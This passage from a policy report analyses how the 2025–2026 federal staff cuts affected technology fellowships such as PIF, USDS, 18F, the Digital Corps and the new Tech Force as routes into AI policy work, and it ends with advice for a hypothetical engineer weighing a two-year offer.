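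The TALENT Act protects the PIF program but not individual fellows' terms, so GSA could dismiss fellows in 2025 and still announce a new class in April 2026. The division that houses PIF, Technology Transformation Services, had lost 67% of its staff by December 2025, when a court ruling led GSA to withdraw plans for further layoffs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA backs off planned layoffs within its technology team after court order* (2025).

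#### Did the fellows get their jobs back?

Many of the dismissed Digital Corps fellows were probably reinstated. On March 13, 2025, James Bredar, a federal judge in Maryland, ordered 18 agencies, including GSA, to reinstate the probationary workers they had fired. Bredar concluded that the government had presented mass layoffs as dismissals for poor performance and had not given states the notice the law requires. The agencies told the court they were complying, but most put the returning workers on paid leave, according to FedScoop's *Agencies that fired 25,000 federal workers comply with court-ordered reinstatements*.

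On April 1 Bredar replaced the order with an injunction for workers who lived or worked in the states that had sued (Maryland Attorney General, *Attorney General Brown Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Trump Administration*, 2025). An appeals court suspended the injunction eight days later (Oregon Department of Justice, *Mass Firings of Probationary Employees*). In September the same court held that the states had no standing to sue, because the employees had suffered most of the harm (Law360, *State of Maryland v. USDA*). Agencies across the government eventually reinstated most of the 24,000 probationary workers they had fired, but then fired thousands of them again, according to Federal Worker Rights.

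The best evidence that Digital Corps fellows returned is the class of 71 that graduated in late July 2026, the programme's largest. If GSA had permanently removed 50 of 70 fellows, only about 20 would have been left to graduate. New recruits are unlikely to have made up the difference. The fellowship lasts two years and fellows typically serve about two and a half, according to MeriTalk, so most of the graduates must have started by mid-2024, well before the dismissals.

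Reinstatement is the most likely explanation, but this is an inference. Kuang, the programme's director, does not mention the dismissals when describing the graduation. WIRED's sources may also have overestimated the losses. A later update, Federal Worker Rights' *Update on litigation over the mass termination of probationary employees*, lists six active class appeals by fired probationary workers, none of them against GSA. This is weak evidence that GSA took people back, since its workers may not have brought a class appeal.

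There is less reason to think that innovation fellows got their tours back. Bredar's order covered GSA's probationary workers, so some fellows may have returned to the payroll. But a fellow who started in June 2024 had only about four months left when the dismissals came. A few weeks of paid leave would have used up much of that time without letting the fellow finish a project or make contacts for the next job. The same order would help someone on a two-year fellowship much more.

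### What happened to the AI Talent Surge's hires

The dismissals also undid much of the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge. Angelica Quirarte, a recruiter who helped hire about 250 AI experts in less than a year, estimated in April 2025 that about 10% of them still worked for the federal government (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden*, TIME). Several other former officials told TIME that most of the Surge's hires had gone. The White House did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

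According to the former officials, many of these people lost their jobs in the wider firing of probationary and fixed-term staff. Others went when DOGE took over USDS or GSA closed 18F. The Surge was especially vulnerable because it had hired quickly and late in Biden's term, so many of its recruits were still on probation when the administration changed.

Quirarte's figure is good evidence of heavy losses, but not of a precise retention rate. It is one recruiter's estimate rather than a count from personnel records, and Quirarte had left the government two months earlier. It also does not separate people the administration dismissed from those who resigned, as Quirarte did after 23 days under Trump despite having planned to stay.

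In April 2025 many reinstated workers were on leave or waiting for the courts, so someone counting former colleagues could easily have treated them as gone. Ten percent of Quirarte's 250 is about 25 people. The Surge's plans for 2024 included 80 Digital Corps fellows, and most of the 71 who graduated in 2026 probably started in 2024. If the 250 included many of those 71, the share who stayed or came back was well above 10%.

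## How far the route can be relied on

Someone who plans to enter AI policy through a short tour is relying on the programme to exist when they apply, the job to last its term, the work to match what the agency advertised, and the tour to lead to another post. The table scores the three programmes by what happened between January 2025 and late 2026. It leaves out next posts because there is too little data to compare the programmes on them.

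| Programme | Does it still recruit? | Did jobs last their term? | Did the work stay as advertised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIF | Yes: GSA announced 17 fellows in April 2026 | Not reliably: GSA dismissed some fellows partway through | Probably, though few projects are AI policy |
| USDS | Doubtful: the office remains under a new name, with unclear staffing | No: about 40 dismissals and 21 resignations in February 2025 | No: the mission changed |
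| 18F | No: GSA closed it in March 2025 | No: the closure ended every job | Yes, until the closure |

PIF does best of the three, but the cuts are still an argument for finding another way into AI policy. That argument depends on three claims, some with much better evidence than others: an administration can end or repurpose almost any of these programmes, later administrations are likely to do it again, and people on short terms are the first to go.

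### Why PIF survived

PIF was the only one of the three backed by a law, the TALENT Act, and it is the only one still recruiting for its original purpose. It also survived deep staff cuts at its parent agency, the General Services Administration (GSA). The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that GSA's workforce fell by 36.8% between December 2024 and January 2026, the largest drop among the 22 agencies that supplied figures after the Education Department's.

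Three programmes are too few to prove that PIF survived because of the law. PIF was also cheap to keep, because host agencies pay for the fellows, and small, with just over 50 fellows in about 2024, according to Presidential Innovation Fellows. But 18F was small too, and GSA closed it. The government also ended the Presidential Management Fellows, a separate programme for people with recent graduate degrees, in 2025, although it dated from 1977 and had 825 finalists for its 2024 class.

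The US Digital Corps, which the Biden administration created in 2021, also outlasted the cuts. But by late May 2026 it had not taken in a class since Trump returned to office, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). New applicants cannot use the programme while it only graduates its existing fellows.

The TALENT Act is probably part of the reason GSA kept recruiting for PIF, but it has done less to maintain the number of places. PIF recruited 17 people in 2026, down from its usual 20 to 35 per class.

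### Will it happen again?

The best reason to treat 2025 as exceptional is the scale of the job losses. The 22 agencies lost a net 256,000 employees in a year, over 11% of their workforce. DOGE has since closed, and the administration is recruiting again. *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (Newhouse, 2026) describes the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) using several of the Biden administration's recruiting methods. *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026) reports that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said at the Digital Corps graduation in July 2026 that "this government has starved for talent".

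The courts and Congress have also set some limits on firings and layoffs. In September 2025 a federal court in California held that the Office of Personnel Management had no authority to direct other agencies to fire their probationary staff, though the government has appealed. Congress blocked formal layoffs from November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 and cancelled those that agencies had begun since October 1.

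But that ban has run out, and the Supreme Court suspended earlier court orders that had paused firings and layoffs. In *Guidance on Executive Order 14356, Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* (Vought and Kupor, 2025), the administration also told agencies that "unprecedented reductions" in staff had made public services more efficient.

Agencies can now dismiss some federal employees much more easily than before. A presidential order moved their posts into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career, and OPM told agencies to notify them within seven days. Government Executive put their number at about 8,000 and described their jobs as policy-related. A technologist in a post close to policy may therefore have less job protection than one who builds software.

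A later president of either party could use the same powers, and a Democrat might be particularly tempted to remove people who came in through a programme associated with Trump. Cuts as deep as those of 2025 probably won't follow every election, but the risk of losing the job is likely to be highest just after a change of president, which is when many of the AI Talent Surge's recruits lost theirs. The next inauguration is in January 2029. Someone who accepts a two-year offer in December 2026 and starts in spring 2027 would still be in the job then, while a one-year tour would have ended in spring 2028.

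### Were short-term staff hit harder?

Events at GSA suggest that they were, but the government-wide figures are inconclusive. About 378,000 people left the 22 agencies in 2025. Of these, 83% retired or resigned, including about 129,000 who had accepted deferred resignation, an offer of paid leave until a set departure date, usually no later than September 30. Agencies recorded only 1.8% of the departures as dismissals during a probationary or trial period and 1.7% as formal layoffs. Fortune (2026) gives a higher figure for layoffs across the government, about 17,000 of 386,826 departures, but that is still under 5%.

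GAO's categories fit short tours badly. One group, which accounts for 10.5% of departures, combines expired temporary appointments with dismissals for poor performance, so a fellow whose term ran out could be counted with someone fired for misconduct. The figure for dismissals on probation also mixes new employees with newly promoted managers.

An earlier edition, GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) for January to June 2025, allows a rough comparison within departments. Its table shows early-tenure staff (those who had not yet served long enough for full status) as a share of the workforce at the start of each quarter and as a share of departures. For January to March, the workforce share is from the end of September 2024.

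| Department | Quarter of 2025 | Share of staff | Share of departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | January to March | 16% | 30% |
| Commerce | April to June | 17% | 9% |
| Agriculture | January to March | 24% | 19% |
| Agriculture | April to June | 25% | 25% |

At Commerce, NIST's parent department, early-tenure staff left at more than twice the rate of their colleagues in the first quarter. They then left at a lower rate, and over the half-year they made up 18% of departures, close to their share of staff. There is no sign that early-tenure staff at Agriculture fared worse than their colleagues.

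Even this comparison is weak evidence about tours, because the early-tenure group includes permanent employees in their first years. GAO lists departures from time-limited jobs separately, but its staffing tables do not show how many people held such jobs, so we cannot calculate a departure rate. Two press counts of technology staff losses are also of limited use, because they do not separate fixed-term from permanent staff. FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026) reports that the government had lost more than 16,500 people in IT roles by late May 2026, while Nextgov/FCW put the loss of technology employees in 2025 at almost 20,000.

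It is therefore plausible that short-term staff were the first to go at GSA, but this is unproven for the government as a whole. Permanent jobs were not secure either. By June 2025 GSA had approved 3,894 people for deferred resignation, nearly 30% of its workforce. The terms on which people left differed more clearly. Those who took deferred resignation kept their salary and benefits for months, while an agency could dismiss a first-year fellow almost at once.

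### The US Tech Force as a test of recovery

The largest attempt to rebuild the route is the US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025. OPM recruits and tests applicants, then puts those who pass on lists that agencies share. Agencies hire from these lists and pay recruits from their own budgets. They hire under Schedule A, the excepted-service authority that USDS and 18F used. Recruits need no degree or minimum experience (Smith 2025, *You can make up to $200K working in Trump’s new ‘Tech Force’*) and can expect $150,000 to $200,000 a year.

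About 40 companies, including Amazon Web Services and Nvidia, are partners in the programme. They help with training, agree to consider former members for jobs, and can nominate their own managers to take leave and lead teams. Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, argues that the government has long forced people into a "false dichotomy" between a federal career and a private one, and so has missed out on most of the country's talent.

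Max Stier, who runs the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that speaks up for the federal workforce, told Axios that Tech Force seemed to overlap heavily with what USDS had done before the administration disbanded it. Kupor answered in Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* that USDS helps agencies with individual projects, whereas Tech Force members work full time for one agency on its leaders' priorities. Tech Force is also much bigger.

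Tech Force has grown far more slowly than planned. OPM wanted 1,000 people by the end of March 2026. By late May, agencies had hired 180 to 200, but only about 10 were at work. That number reached about 60 in June and "just about 500" by November 17, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). OPM insists it will still meet its goal.

Five hundred recruits replace only a small fraction of the technologists who left, but they are about twice as many as the AI Talent Surge hired in a year and nearly 30 times the 2026 PIF class. For someone who just wants a short technology job in government, there has been a real recovery in openings.

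#### What held it up

Officials mostly blame the way agencies hire. Kupor told Nextgov/FCW that personnel offices were not used to central lists and were confused about whether laid-off federal workers had priority, which he said they don't under Schedule A. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, pointed to slow onboarding. Pete Waterman, who directs FedRAMP, GSA's programme for approving cloud services, wrote in a post that the preference for veterans in federal hiring had made things difficult. FedScoop reports that he was temporarily placed on administrative leave because of the post.

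The problem was delays in hiring, not a shortage of candidates. On June 2, Kupor (2026), in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions*, listed 911 vetted Tech Force candidates whom agencies could hire immediately, and urged agencies to remove delays over interviews, funding and security checks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* describes similar problems in earlier pooled hiring, with agencies that screened candidates a second or third time or were slow to hire once a list was ready. The 2025 cuts probably made matters worse, since OPM lost about a third of its staff.

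The Presidential Management Fellows programme also left the final hiring decision to agencies after OPM had vetted the candidates. In its last ten years, an average of half the finalists found no federal post, according to LawAI. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and LawAI suspects that long waits drove some finalists to other jobs. FedManager's *OPM Pushes Agencies to Prioritize Tech Hiring in New Workforce Planning Guidance* reports that OPM told agencies in August 2026 to reserve posts and money for technology hires. That should help Tech Force candidates, but being on a list still does not guarantee them a job.

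The programme has done much less to restore the route into AI policy. OPM told government lawyers that members would work on "discrete technology projects and not in policymaking positions", according to the Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026). Kupor planned to have those at OPM look for fraud in federal employees' health insurance.

#### Managers on loan from technology companies

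Managers from partner companies can remain employees there on unpaid leave and keep receiving stock from earlier awards. By March 2026 more than 20 companies had agreed to take part, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir. Federal law bars outside pay for government work, so OPM asked the Justice Department whether the stock counts as such pay. The department concluded that it generally doesn't, provided the company awarded it for past work on a schedule that was already fixed. It also advised companies to settle any discretionary stock awards before nominating anyone.

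In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), two ethics specialists questioned the ruling. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked why the government was replacing its own workforce with people who "may still be beholden to an outside employer". Richard Painter, a former ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, objected to officials advising on AI while holding AI stock. An OPM spokesperson replied that the ruling brought clarity and would help the government recruit top talent.

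The ruling does not really address Painter's objection, because it deals with outside pay and OPM had asked the department to assume that members would stay out of any matter affecting their company. That is easy enough for a chip company's manager rebuilding a benefits website, but much harder for an AI company's manager helping a department choose its AI tools. Few managers were involved at first, with about 15 in the pipeline in late May, so the objection is more about how the programme might grow than about anything managers are known to have done.

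### Weighing an offer in late 2026

In a hypothetical case, an engineer who has spent five years at a large, publicly traded AI company wants to move into AI policy. In December 2026, a federal department offers them a two-year Tech Force job at grade GS-14, helping to introduce AI tools.

The job is in the excepted service, so the engineer starts with a trial period. GAO says these periods generally last one or two years, so the trial could cover the whole tour. The engineer could ask whether the department can use direct hire instead, a faster way into the regular civil service. Government Executive (2024) reported that OPM had authorized direct hire through 2028 for several kinds of AI job, including computer scientists and engineers. If the department refuses, the engineer can still accept the offer, but should have enough savings to cope with an early exit. They also shouldn't resign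 from any current position until the background check is complete. LawAI estimates that security clearances usually take two to six months or more.

The department pays the salary, so the engineer should ask whether it has set aside money for both years. With a PIF offer, the engineer should ask both GSA and the host agency.

Tech Force teams report to the head of the agency or someone the head chooses, and many members work in self-contained teams. This could put the engineer close to senior officials or cut them off from the career staff who write the department's rules. Knowing the day-to-day supervisor's name and job should help the engineer judge which is more likely. A supervisor in the office of the chief AI officer would be a strong reason to accept.

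An engineer who plans to return to the same company may be able to take unpaid leave, if the company agrees. The Justice Department's reasoning should then let existing stock awards continue. That reasoning can apply outside Tech Force, so an innovation fellow could probably use it too. But OPM expects mainly the loaned managers to rely on it, and an engineer who applied independently can't assume that the company will agree to leave. The Justice Department's opinion does not cover start-ups, and according to the opinion, new stock awards during government service could break the law. The engineer should get the leave and the right to return in writing.

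However, taking leave from an AI company can limit the engineer's work on AI policy. An employee who holds the company's stock has to stay out of government matters that affect the company, which could rule out many of the department's decisions about AI. Resigning and selling the stock would remove most of the conflict, but also the guarantee of a job to return to. Before choosing, it would help the engineer to ask the department's ethics office for a written list of what they could not work on.

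Finishing the tour would not by itself make the engineer eligible for a permanent federal job without open competition. LawAI proposed that the president give Tech Force members this eligibility, which former Peace Corps volunteers already have. The House bill of November 2026 is also meant to speed up the move to a permanent job, but it has not become law. The engineer should therefore expect to compete for the next job and start looking well before the term ends.

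On these facts, the engineer should probably accept if the company puts the leave in writing and the ethics office lets them work on the department's own AI rules. If the ethics limits confine them to software unrelated to AI, the tour would do little for a policy career, and applying to Horizon or TechCongress would be a better use of the next year. If the company refuses leave, they should accept only if they could afford to lose the job after a few months and are willing to return to industry.
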